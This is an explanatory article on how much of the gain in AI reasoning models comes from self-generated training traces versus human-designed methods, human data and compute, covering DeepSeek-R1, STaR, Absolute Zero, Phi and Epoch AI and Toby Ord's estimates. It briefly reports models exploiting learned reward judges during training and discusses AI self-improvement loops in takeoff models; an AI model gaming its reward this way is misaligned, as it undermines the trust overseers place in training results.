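# How much of the progress in AI reasoning models comes from data the models generated themselves, and how much from human-designed methods?

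## What are reasoning models, and what could have made them better?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a trace or chain of thought, before it answers. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Users could get older language models to show some working by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", but reasoning models go through a stage of training aimed at the steps themselves.

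Reasoning models became widely known in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1. Over the next two years, language models became much better at mathematics, programming and science. Part of the training behind that gain uses text that the models wrote themselves. The rest of the gain must come from methods that people devised, problems and answers that people supplied, or more computing power. The way developers make these models makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

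### How developers train a reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining. The model processes an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next token a little better. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the base of its reasoning model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe that text in *DeepSeek-R1* as web pages and e-books with a substantial share of mathematics and code. They think this exposure lets the base model produce plausible attempts at hard problems before any reasoning training starts.

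Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. According to Guo and colleagues, the solutions people write down often leave out the checking and second thoughts behind them, so a model trained on these solutions gets few examples of that part of reasoning.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem, a verifier checks whether the answer is right, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. The model doesn't need an example response to copy. The verifier can be an answer key, a test suite for a program, a proof checker, or another model acting as judge.

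One problem in Guo and colleagues' paper is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. When a = 3, this gives 1, which is easy to confirm by hand. Suppose this problem comes up during training.

In each training step, DeepSeek had the model write 16 separate traces for each of 32 questions. The traces differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. One might square both sides twice, reach a fourth-degree polynomial and add up its four roots to get zero. That is wrong because squaring brings in false solutions, in this case three of the four roots. Another might take the same route, test each root in the original equation, and keep the one that works.

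The verifier here is a short program that compares only the model's final answer with the key, so a trace that reaches the right expression through a bad argument passes. A correct trace can also fail, because a crude checker might not recognize that √(a − 3/4) − 1/2 equals the answer above. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 150 studies and system reports, lists both weaknesses among the known faults of automatic verifiers.

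Suppose four of the sixteen traces pass. DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each trace by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below its group's average. The four good traces score about +1.7 each and the twelve bad ones about −0.6. The program then adjusts the weights to make the good traces more likely and the bad ones less likely. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting too far from a recent copy of the model keep the training stable. If all sixteen traces had passed, or all had failed, every score would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Problems are therefore useful only if the model being trained solves them some of the time, and some developers remove the rest.

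DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps, producing about 5.3 million traces. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer. Guo and colleagues show what an intermediate version did with the problem above. It squared both sides, reached the polynomial, broke off with "Wait, wait", and started again from the original equation. No fine-tuning example had shown it how to do that, although its pretraining text may well have included passages where people change their minds.

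The traces in this procedure are self-generated data, meaning training data in which the model or an earlier version of it wrote the traces. DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 traces at a time and split them across 16 updates, so the model learning from a trace could be 15 updates ahead of the version that wrote it.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model this run produced, mixed languages and was hard to read. To make DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, the company first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples in a readable, conversational style, then ran reinforcement learning. Next it had the resulting model write many solutions and fine-tuned on the best ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, reports about 800,000 samples in this set, including some non-reasoning data. A last round of reinforcement learning added models trained to score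 helpfulness and safety. So a model can learn from its own reasoning traces by imitation as well as by reinforcement.

Training a model on traces from a different, usually stronger model is called distillation, and the model that produces the traces is called the teacher. DeepSeek used R1's traces to train a family of smaller models. Some companies have also used other companies' models as teachers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reported in 2025 that Nvidia had trained its Llama-Nemotron model on data from DeepSeek-R1, and that Microsoft had trained its Phi-4-reasoning model on data from OpenAI's o3-mini.

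Inference scaling happens after training and doesn't change the model's weights. The developer or user uses more computing power on each question, by letting the model write a longer trace or by having it write many traces and choosing among their answers. OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the same model's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to pick from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

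### The four candidate causes

Self-generated data is the most striking possible source of the improvement. R1-Zero went from weak to strong at competition mathematics without any human-written solutions in its reasoning training, and Guo and colleagues describe the process as "self-evolution". If that description is right, much of the improvement came from the model itself, and a better model should contribute more.

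But R1-Zero also depended on many human-designed methods, which are changes researchers devise to the training method, architecture or procedure. One was GRPO. The older algorithm it replaced needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how well an attempt is going, while GRPO uses comparisons within each group of attempts instead. Another was the decision to skip supervised fine-tuning. Even small choices had visible effects. DeepSeek at first capped each trace at 32,768 tokens, and when it doubled the cap after 8,200 steps, both trace length and scores jumped. Epoch AI calls reasoning training as a whole a major algorithmic innovation, very roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute on the benchmarks it studied.

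Human-made data covers problems, answer keys, expert demonstrations and training environments. An environment is a workspace, such as a code repository or a website, in which the model takes actions and software checks the result. In the example above, the sixteen traces about nested square roots would be useless without the answer key. Guo and colleagues say that reasoning develops from hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute, rather than from large-scale human annotation. Someone still has to supply the questions and the verifier. Some newer systems let models invent their own problems, but Li and colleagues argue that this moves human selection into whatever decides which generated attempts count, such as a code interpreter or a majority vote. Epoch AI worries that developers may not find or generate enough suitable problems to keep scaling.

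Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a system, is used to train the model, answer questions, and generate data. OpenAI reports that o1's scores rose smoothly with both more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Its successor, o3, used ten times as much training compute, which Epoch AI takes to mean compute for the reasoning stage alone. More compute also allows more self-generated data, since each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million traces took compute to generate.

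These causes can substitute for one another. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining for Phi-4-reasoning, and less than 1% as much for Llama-Nemotron, yet both models score well on benchmarks. Both had first learned from another model's traces, so these figures leave out part of the compute behind their reasoning, which went into training that earlier model.

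These causes also overlap. In the worked example, the model wrote the four accepted traces, a person probably wrote the answer key, DeepSeek's researchers designed the update rule, and the whole step ran on purchased hardware. The step achieves nothing without the key, the rule or the hardware, and it becomes distillation if a stronger model's traces replace the model's own. For this reason, Li and colleagues warn against crediting a gain to the training algorithm just because that is the part a developer published. Two recipes with the same algorithm can differ in their problems, in who wrote the traces and in what checked them. Some data is also hard to assign to any one cause. For example, DeepSeek's pretraining text included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

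### From o1 to the models of late 2026

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, and released an early version the same day. The company hid the raw reasoning traces from users, partly for competitive reasons. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 as a model anyone could download, along with an unusually detailed account of its training, which is why much of the public evidence concerns R1. By then OpenAI had also announced o3.

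New models followed in quick succession over the next twenty months. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might come to see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but does not say how much each contributed.

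Two newer models were at or near the top in late November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup drawn from the developers' own pages, dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to November 9 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to November 17. Fable 5.2 had by then taken first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, with a score of 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, 2026). OpenAI's own comparison puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

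TecAdmin notes that neither model lets users turn reasoning off. In 2024, anyone could get a rough idea of what reasoning training added by comparing o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor without that training. The newest models have no such counterpart.

### Why takeoff models need the answer

The split between self-generated data and human-designed methods matters most to people who build takeoff models, which are sets of equations for how fast AI would progress once it contributes to its own development. The simplest kind has one feedback loop, in which better AI does more of the research, the research produces better methods, and those methods produce better AI. Whether that loop speeds up or dies away depends on how fast new ideas become harder to find. Self-generated data suggests a second loop that needs no new ideas, in which a better model writes better traces and those traces train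 a better successor. If much of the past gain came that way, a takeoff model with only the research loop leaves out a source of acceleration and probably overstates how much progress researchers caused. If the gain came from people's ideas, and the traces were just the material people applied them to, adding a data loop counts the same progress twice. Developers have begun to treat the research loop as a present concern. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

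## How large is the gain to be divided, and how much of it is longer thinking?

Benchmark scores alone are not a usable measure of the gain, because ten points on one test can be much harder to win than ten on another, and no score can go above 100%. Researchers at Epoch AI have therefore converted scores into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. Their first estimates combine the gain from the training with the gain from letting the model write for longer, and most of the later argument is about how to separate the two.

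### Converting scores into compute

Before reasoning models existed, models in one developer's line scored higher when they were pretrained with more compute. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI used this pattern to estimate the score to expect from any amount of compute. They collected training compute and benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT series and fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to them.

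Ho and Berg then compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which is o1 at its highest reasoning setting. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute a GPT model without reasoning training would need to match o1-high's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the ratio was about 9. But they think the reasoning models they studied most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

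The method is fragile at high scores. Suppose ten times the compute lifts a model from 50% to 75%. On a standard S-curve, the next tenfold increase takes it to 90% and the one after that to about 96%. A reasoning model that scores 96% would then have a 1,000-fold gain over a model that scores 50%, and one more percentage point would nearly double the estimate. Some of the implied training runs are also impossible. Ho and Berg concede that there isn't enough text to pretrain a model many orders of magnitude larger than xAI's Grok 4.

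They repeated the calculation for other pairs of OpenAI models and for two sets of mathematics problems, the hardest level of MATH (a collection of high-school competition problems) and OTIS Mock AIME, an imitation of the AIME. They also tried Anthropic's Claude models. The Claude estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10, and the OpenAI estimates were broadly similar. Gains of this size plausibly make reasoning training a bigger advance on these benchmarks than the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

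Ho and Berg also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to separate the gain from training from the gain from longer thinking, because users can switch its extended thinking on or off. They treated it as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, which is a guess. They attributed the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off to training, and the gain with thinking on, measured at three budgets, to training and longer thinking together. Dividing the combined gain by the training gain gave a roughly even split between the two. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain means a little over threefold from each.

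Ho and Berg call several parts of their own method "quite suspicious". The total gain depends on how long the reasoning model thinks, so there is no single number. Newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes all of their improvement to compute. This overstates the effect of compute, which would make the gain from reasoning look too small. They also had few data points, and some models may have seen benchmark questions in training. The gain varies by task as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on Mock AIME was four times its gain on GPQA Diamond, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI tracks showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. The factor of 10 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for tasks with checkable answers.

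### Holding the token count fixed

Ho and Berg's even split counts some of the effect of longer writing as training, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 even with extended thinking off. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, used the same data in October 2025 to remove that effect.

Ord plotted 3.7's score at each thinking setting against the number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. The points fell close to a straight line. He extended the line back to 3.5's token count and compared the two models' scores there. The gap between them is the gain from training at equal length, and the remaining rise to 3.7's best score is the gain from longer traces.

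| Benchmark | Added by training at equal length | Added by longer traces | Share from longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

If 3.7 also had a better base model than 3.5, the true contribution of reasoning training would be even smaller. The straight line is a bigger problem. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the true relationship must curve somewhere, and on Mock AIME the line runs close to 0%. Ord says that using an S-shaped curve changes the numbers, but training still accounts for much less of the gain than longer thinking. His result differs from the even split partly because he divides percentage points, while Ho and Berg divide multiples of compute.

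In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord holds the token count fixed because he wants to know who pays for the gain, and when. He estimates that the total training cost of the first reasoning models was about 1.01 times that of their base models. If the headline scores need 30 times as many tokens, the developer pays 30 times as much for every answer. A company can spread the cost of training over many users, but it has to pay for the extra tokens again with each question.

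### Would longer traces have helped without the training?

Ord's split works well for the question about costs but less well for the question of what caused the gain, because it attributes to longer traces improvements that may have been impossible before the training. Ord says that training unlocked the ability to make good use of traces about 30 times as long.

The comparison on MATH includes 3.5 at its usual length and 3.7 at both that length (read off the line) and great length, but not 3.5 at great length. If the older model would have gained nothing from the greater length, all 34 points depended on the training. If it would have gained 28 points, Ord's figures would stand whether one counted the training or the length first. The training's share could therefore be anywhere between 6 and 34 points, depending on the missing result.

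*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) comes close to supplying it, on a smaller scale. The researchers trained models that could already reason on mathematics problems, with a different cap on trace length for each run, then tested every model with a cap of 4,096 tokens. On problems like those in training, raising the training cap above 256 tokens brought no clear improvement. On unfamiliar problems, accuracy rose steadily with the training cap. This supports the objection to Ord, since models that had practised only short traces did worse even when allowed to write as much as the others. However, the models trained with higher caps may simply have written longer traces in the test, since the same cap does not guarantee the same length.

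Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, argues more broadly that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they could not have done before with any amount of test-time compute, including many of the long software tasks that the evaluation group METR uses. The reply accepts that most of these tasks need long outputs. It makes little sense to divide the gain on such tasks between training and output length, because the model needs both to succeed.

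Training can still raise scores at a fixed length, and a study better controlled than the Claude comparison measured the gain in one setting. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company ByteDance on competitive programming. As training went on, the model wrote longer traces, and its accuracy on 456 hard problems rose in step with the logarithm of their length. Because training and length increased together, that pattern alone can't show which one raised accuracy.

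Zhang and colleagues then changed the training so that the model learned to judge whether a given solution was correct before it learned to solve problems. For this warm-up they used about 160,000 solutions from earlier training runs, labelled by running each program against its tests. The model reached about 38% accuracy with the warm-up and 33% without it, at a similar length of about 70,000 tokens. A second change needed no new data. The original setup gave no reward to any solution longer than 90,000 tokens. The team replaced that fixed limit with one drawn at random between 60,000 and 90,000, so that the expected reward for a correct answer falls gradually over that range. Accuracy then rose faster with length.

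The warm-up's five-point gain has mixed causes, like the gain in the square-root example, because the idea about the order of lessons helped only when combined with solutions generated in earlier runs.

### The tenfold step from o1 to o3

Epoch AI and Ord each divide the gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. For a later step, from o1 to o3, the most useful fact is that training compute increased tenfold, which OpenAI showed on a graph of AIME scores in its o3 launch presentation.

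Josh You of Epoch AI thinks the graph counts only the compute for reasoning training, because the earliest version of o1 on it used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved roughly a quarter of the problems. If the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would have had to train that version with a tiny fraction of the compute of a normal pretraining run, and such a model would almost certainly fail at competition mathematics.

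The size of a tenfold increase depends on its starting point, which OpenAI has not given. You uses DeepSeek-R1 as a stand-in and cites an estimate that its reinforcement learning generated about 2 trillion tokens, at about 20% of the cost of pretraining. The token count looks high. Even if each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million traces had reached the length cap in force at the time, they would total about 210 billion tokens. R1's later rounds of reinforcement learning would have to have generated more than eight times that many to bring the total to 2 trillion. The starting point was probably lower, which would make the early tenfold steps even cheaper than You assumed.

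Ord estimated how much the step improved performance. On OpenAI's original o1 charts, 100 times more thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, moving from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times the compute. The o3 graph is consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. He therefore estimates that ten times the reasoning-training compute improves scores about as much as using three times the tokens. He finds the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. That would match another tenfold increase in training, but OpenAI has not said whether there was one.

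Epoch AI replied to Ord that this evidence is thin, because the original chart had no numbers on its compute axis and Ord estimated his slopes from a handful of points. Ord did find a later version of the chart with relative numbers, which answers the first objection but not the second. Epoch AI also pointed out that the slope can vary. In one study at much smaller scale, a different reinforcement learning algorithm improved scores more than twice as fast per increase in compute as GRPO did, and better and more varied training tasks probably helped as well. Josh You had earlier raised a similar doubt about whether compute explains the gains, allowing that "innovations in data or algorithms" might have caused most of the progress.

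Scaling up reasoning training is cheap only while it is a small share of the total training cost. Ord estimates that going from o1 to o3 raised the total by only about a tenth, because reasoning training started so small. Once reasoning training costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in it multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 reached that point in July 2025, and Ord expected only another jump or two from scaling up reasoning training after GPT-5.

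The AI company Reflection generated more than 100 million traces over four weeks of reinforcement learning, nearly 20 times as many as R1-Zero, and found that its model's abilities did not plateau as compute increased (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). This is consistent with Ord's estimate, because he expects each tenfold increase in compute to keep helping but soon to become prohibitively expensive.

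### The rise from GPT-4o to the models of 2026

To compare models across generations, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table gives values Epoch AI published from data it accessed on September 1, 2026.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
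|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Claude Fable 5 still had the highest score when Epoch AI took its data, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. From GPT-4o to Fable 5, the top score on the index rose by about 34 points in 25 months. Some of that gain would probably have happened without reasoning models. The best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year up to early 2025, while the best reasoning models have gained about 14 a year. If the slower trend had continued, it would have accounted for about 13 of the 34 points, leaving about 21 for everything that came with reasoning models. However, this estimate depends on extending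 a trend line based on ten older models 15 months past the last of them.

The timing also gives some reason for caution. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Epoch AI says only that the two roughly coincide. The gap may only reflect the difficulty of dating a change in noisy data, but something other than reasoning models may also have begun to speed up progress.

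Only about 14 of the 34 points gained on the index came between GPT-4o and o1, and other first reasoning models gained less over earlier models. DeepSeek-R1 scores 6.6 points above DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 7.5 above the version of 3.5 that Ho and Berg paired it with. The careful estimates of how much gain came from training and how much from longer thinking all cover the step from a standard model to a first reasoning model. About 20 points came after o1, and the table lacks the token counts needed to divide them.

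As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a breakdown of how much of the gain between this year's successive reasoning models comes from longer thinking. Ord's comparisons of o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5 come closest, but they only cover models up to 2025. Developers could do this easily, since they have every intermediate version of their models and can run each at any length. Outsiders have only the finished products, which differ from their predecessors in pretraining and data as well as reasoning training. If they compared two of these products at equal length, they would be attributing the effects of all those changes to reinforcement learning.

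Longer thinking appears to explain less of the recent gains than of the first one. Epoch AI's reply to Ord compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. By December, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. Part of the reduction may come from a larger model, since each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost about three times as much. Part may come from learning to reason more concisely, which developers can teach by training on shorter successful traces, so one generation's long reasoning can become training data for the next.

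Developers' own reports on their newest models suggest the same. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, its in-house test of professional work, while writing 22% fewer tokens, so longer output can't explain the gain. There is even less evidence for Anthropic's latest model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, but gives no token count for either.

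## Which data counts as self-generated, and how can overlapping causes be separated?

Comparing models at equal length isolates the gain from training, but it doesn't show how much of that gain came from text the models wrote themselves. To find out, an analyst must first decide which data counts as self-generated, because nearly every training recipe combines human and model work. The analyst must then divide the credit between causes that have little effect separately but a large effect together. Even with perfect measurements, the share credited to self-generated data can be an eighth of the gain or three quarters of it, depending on how the analyst sets up the calculation.

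### Four questions to ask of a training recipe

Most of what matters in a recipe is who wrote the problems, who wrote the traces, what checks the traces, and who designed the procedure. Whether data counts as self-generated depends only on whether the model or an earlier version of it wrote the traces. The other three factors show how much outside work went into self-generated data.

An early recipe of this kind is STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, and questions with known answers, including 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense. They prompted the model with ten worked examples to write a trace and an answer for every question. They discarded the traces that led to wrong answers, fine-tuned the model on the rest, and used the improved model to write the next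 batch. On the common-sense questions, the final model scored 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

This loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because a problem it fails adds nothing to the next batch. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each failed problem as a hint and asked for a trace leading to it. They then trained the model on that trace as if it had never seen the hint. These traces are self-generated because the model wrote them, but each one depends on an answer the model was given.

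DeepSeek-R1-Zero had much the same division of labour. The problems and answer keys came from outside, and the model generated the traces. DeepSeek's researchers chose the reward and the GRPO update. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to the required format, which placed the reasoning inside designated tags. The researchers decided against using a learned model to judge answers to reasoning problems because they had seen models exploit such judges during training.

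STaR and R1-Zero are closer than they look. Zelikman and colleagues write the aim of training as the expected number of correct answers. The gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the weights, is then

Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r̂ | x) ]

where x is the question, r̂ the trace, ŷ the model's answer and y the right answer. The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong attempts drop out of the sum. Discarding the wrong traces and fine-tuning on the rest approximates this. GRPO also uses the wrong attempts, by making them less likely. The two recipes therefore share the source of their traces and differ mainly in the update rule, which people designed.

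Whether a sample counts as self-generated depends on which model trains on it, so nobody can tell from the text alone. For example, R1's own checkpoint wrote about 600,000 of the samples in R1's second round of fine-tuning. Those samples are self-generated data for R1, but they are teacher traces for a smaller model that trains on them, because R1 wrote them.

The Phi series, a line of small models from Microsoft, is known for training on synthetic text, which is text written by a model to serve as training data. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the first, a coding model called phi-1, in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. Repeated requests for a coding textbook tend to produce the same material, so they varied the topic and the intended reader.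 Another six billion tokens were code from the web, chosen by a simple classifier that they trained on GPT-4's ratings of about 100,000 samples for educational value. None of this data is self-generated, because phi-1 wrote none of it.

Later Phi models used more synthetic text but still depended on human selection. Microsoft's researchers picked 20,000 topics to seed about 20 billion tokens for phi-1.5, and concluded in *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) that a good dataset takes careful choice of topics and repeated revision as well as computing power. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes about 400 billion synthetic tokens in 50 types of dataset. Each type was generated from its own set of seeds, such as excerpts the researchers selected from web pages, books and code. They checked the generated code by running it.

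*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) went further than the others in removing people from problem writing. Its model writes its own problems, all about short Python programs. One such program might double a number and add one. In a deduction task, the model sees the program and the input 3 and must predict the output, 7. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output 7 and must find an input that produces it. In an induction task, it sees some input-output pairs and a short description and must write the program. A Python interpreter computes the correct output when the model proposes a task and checks the answer when the model attempts one.

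The model also earns a reward for proposing tasks. If it solves one of its own tasks a quarter of the time, the proposal earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If it always or never solves the task, the proposal earns nothing, for the same reason that GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass or all fail. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. Although they describe this as training with zero data, they chose the three kinds of task, wrote the prompts and rewards, and excluded programs that used certain packages or gave different outputs when run twice. The model had also already learned from its pretraining text.

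| Recipe | Who wrote the problems? | Who wrote the traces? | What checks them? | What did people design? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Mostly people | The model, prompted with ten worked examples | Answer keys | The filter, the hints and the repeated fine-tuning | Self-generated |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Mostly people | The model | Answer keys and test cases | GRPO, the reward and the format | Self-generated |
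| Model distilled from R1 | Mostly people | R1 | Answer keys or a judge model, if the developer filters R1's traces | The choice of teacher, the filter and the fine-tuning | Teacher traces |
| Phi series | A different model, from topics or excerpts that people chose | A different model (GPT-3.5 for phi-1) | For phi-4's code, running it | The topics, seeds and prompts | Teacher traces |
| Absolute Zero | The model | The model | A Python interpreter | The task types, rewards and exclusions | Self-generated |

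Some training data comes from both models and people. For R1's first fine-tuning set, DeepSeek had R1-Zero write several reasoning traces for each of a few thousand problems and kept the readable ones with correct answers. Annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the output. R1-Zero and R1 were trained from the same base model, so the reasoning is arguably self-generated, while the style is partly human.

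The phrase "an earlier version" is also imprecise. A developer may train a new model on traces from its previous one, which was pretrained separately. It makes sense to count the previous model as an earlier version if the concern is whether each generation improves the data for the next, though a stricter reader could call it a teacher.

### Why RLVR belongs under both headings

RLVR doesn't fit under "self-generated data" or "human algorithmic innovation" alone, because it needs both the model's traces and a human-designed update rule. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines RLVR as "an algorithmic approach", but describes DeepSeek's version as data generation and training in a single loop.

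One argument for crediting everything to the algorithm uses the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Zhao and colleagues compare their own system to it. AlphaZero's algorithm produced its training games, so on this view there is no separate data to credit. The same would hold for R1-Zero's traces, which did not exist until people devised a procedure to produce and use them.

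However, the same algorithm gives different results depending on which model generates the traces. When a weak model attempts hard problems, most of its groups of sixteen traces contain no correct one, so GRPO has little to reinforce. A stronger model gains more from the same code, so the algorithm can't explain the difference.

Each argument is right about one half of the procedure, and defining either category more sharply wouldn't resolve the conflict. The gain from RLVR belongs to both categories, so the analyst has to work out how much of it depends on combining self-generated data with human-designed methods.

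### Self-play moves human choices into the verifier

The point Li and colleagues make about self-invented problems applies to Absolute Zero, even though its model writes the tasks as well as the traces, because human choices remain in whatever decides which attempts count. They call this the "anchor". The anchor is an answer key in STaR, the Python interpreter in Absolute Zero, and the majority answer among a model's own attempts in a method called TTRL.

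This is a good reason not to describe any of these systems as free of human input, but the kind of input also matters. An answer key takes human effort for every problem, so the human contribution to R1-Zero grew with its training set. Absolute Zero relies on the Python interpreter, which people wrote once, for other purposes, and which can check another million tasks without further human work. Its human contribution is therefore roughly fixed, and the contribution per task would shrink if the system ran for longer.

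An interpreter can check a program's output but can't grade medical advice, so relying on one narrows the range of tasks. Majority votes apply more widely, but Li and colleagues warn that these labels can become less accurate as the generated tasks get harder, which is when a model has most to learn from them.

Models can also help build the verifier. While preparing R1, DeepSeek collected 7,655 competitive-programming problems from two contest sites that don't publish their test cases. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate candidate tests. The researchers then filtered these model-generated tests using contest submissions, presumably written mostly by people. They used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then selected tests that caught incorrect submissions.

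### Dividing a gain between two causes

Suppose a lab trains a model in four ways and gives each version the same test. With human-written solutions, the model scores 20 under an old training method and 30 under a new one. With traces it wrote itself, it scores 25 under the old method and 60 under the new one. The new method adds 10 points alone and the model's own traces add 5, but together they add 40. These numbers are invented, but RLVR seems to produce this kind of large joint effect.

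The total gain is 40 points, and there are several ways to divide it.

| How to assign credit | New method | Self-generated data | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each from the full recipe | 60 − 25 = 35 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 65 |
| Add each to the old recipe | 30 − 20 = 10 | 25 − 20 = 5 | 15 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | (10 + 35) / 2 = 22.5 | (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5 | 40 |

Most ablations remove one ingredient from the finished recipe and measure how much performance is lost. This is the right figure for a developer deciding whether to drop that ingredient. But the losses for the two ingredients add up to 65 points when the whole gain is 40, because 25 points of the gain appear only when both ingredients are present and are counted twice.

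Adding one ingredient to the old recipe shows how much it helps without the other new ingredients, which is useful to a developer who can make only one change. This method credits the ingredients with 15 points in total and leaves the 25 joint points unassigned.

An analyst could also credit each ingredient with the improvement that came when it was added. If the new method was added first, it gets 10 points and the data gets 30. If the data was added first, it gets 5 and the method gets 35. Self-generated data is therefore responsible for three quarters of the gain in the first case and an eighth in the second, although the finished models are identical.

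Gunasekar and colleagues added a data filter and then synthetic textbooks, so their results credit each in that order. Their small test model scored 12.19% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, after training on unfiltered code. It scored 17.68% after training on filtered code and 20.12% when they added the textbooks. The textbooks are credited with about 2.4 points because they were added after the filter. Crediting the textbooks first would require a run that combined them with unfiltered code.

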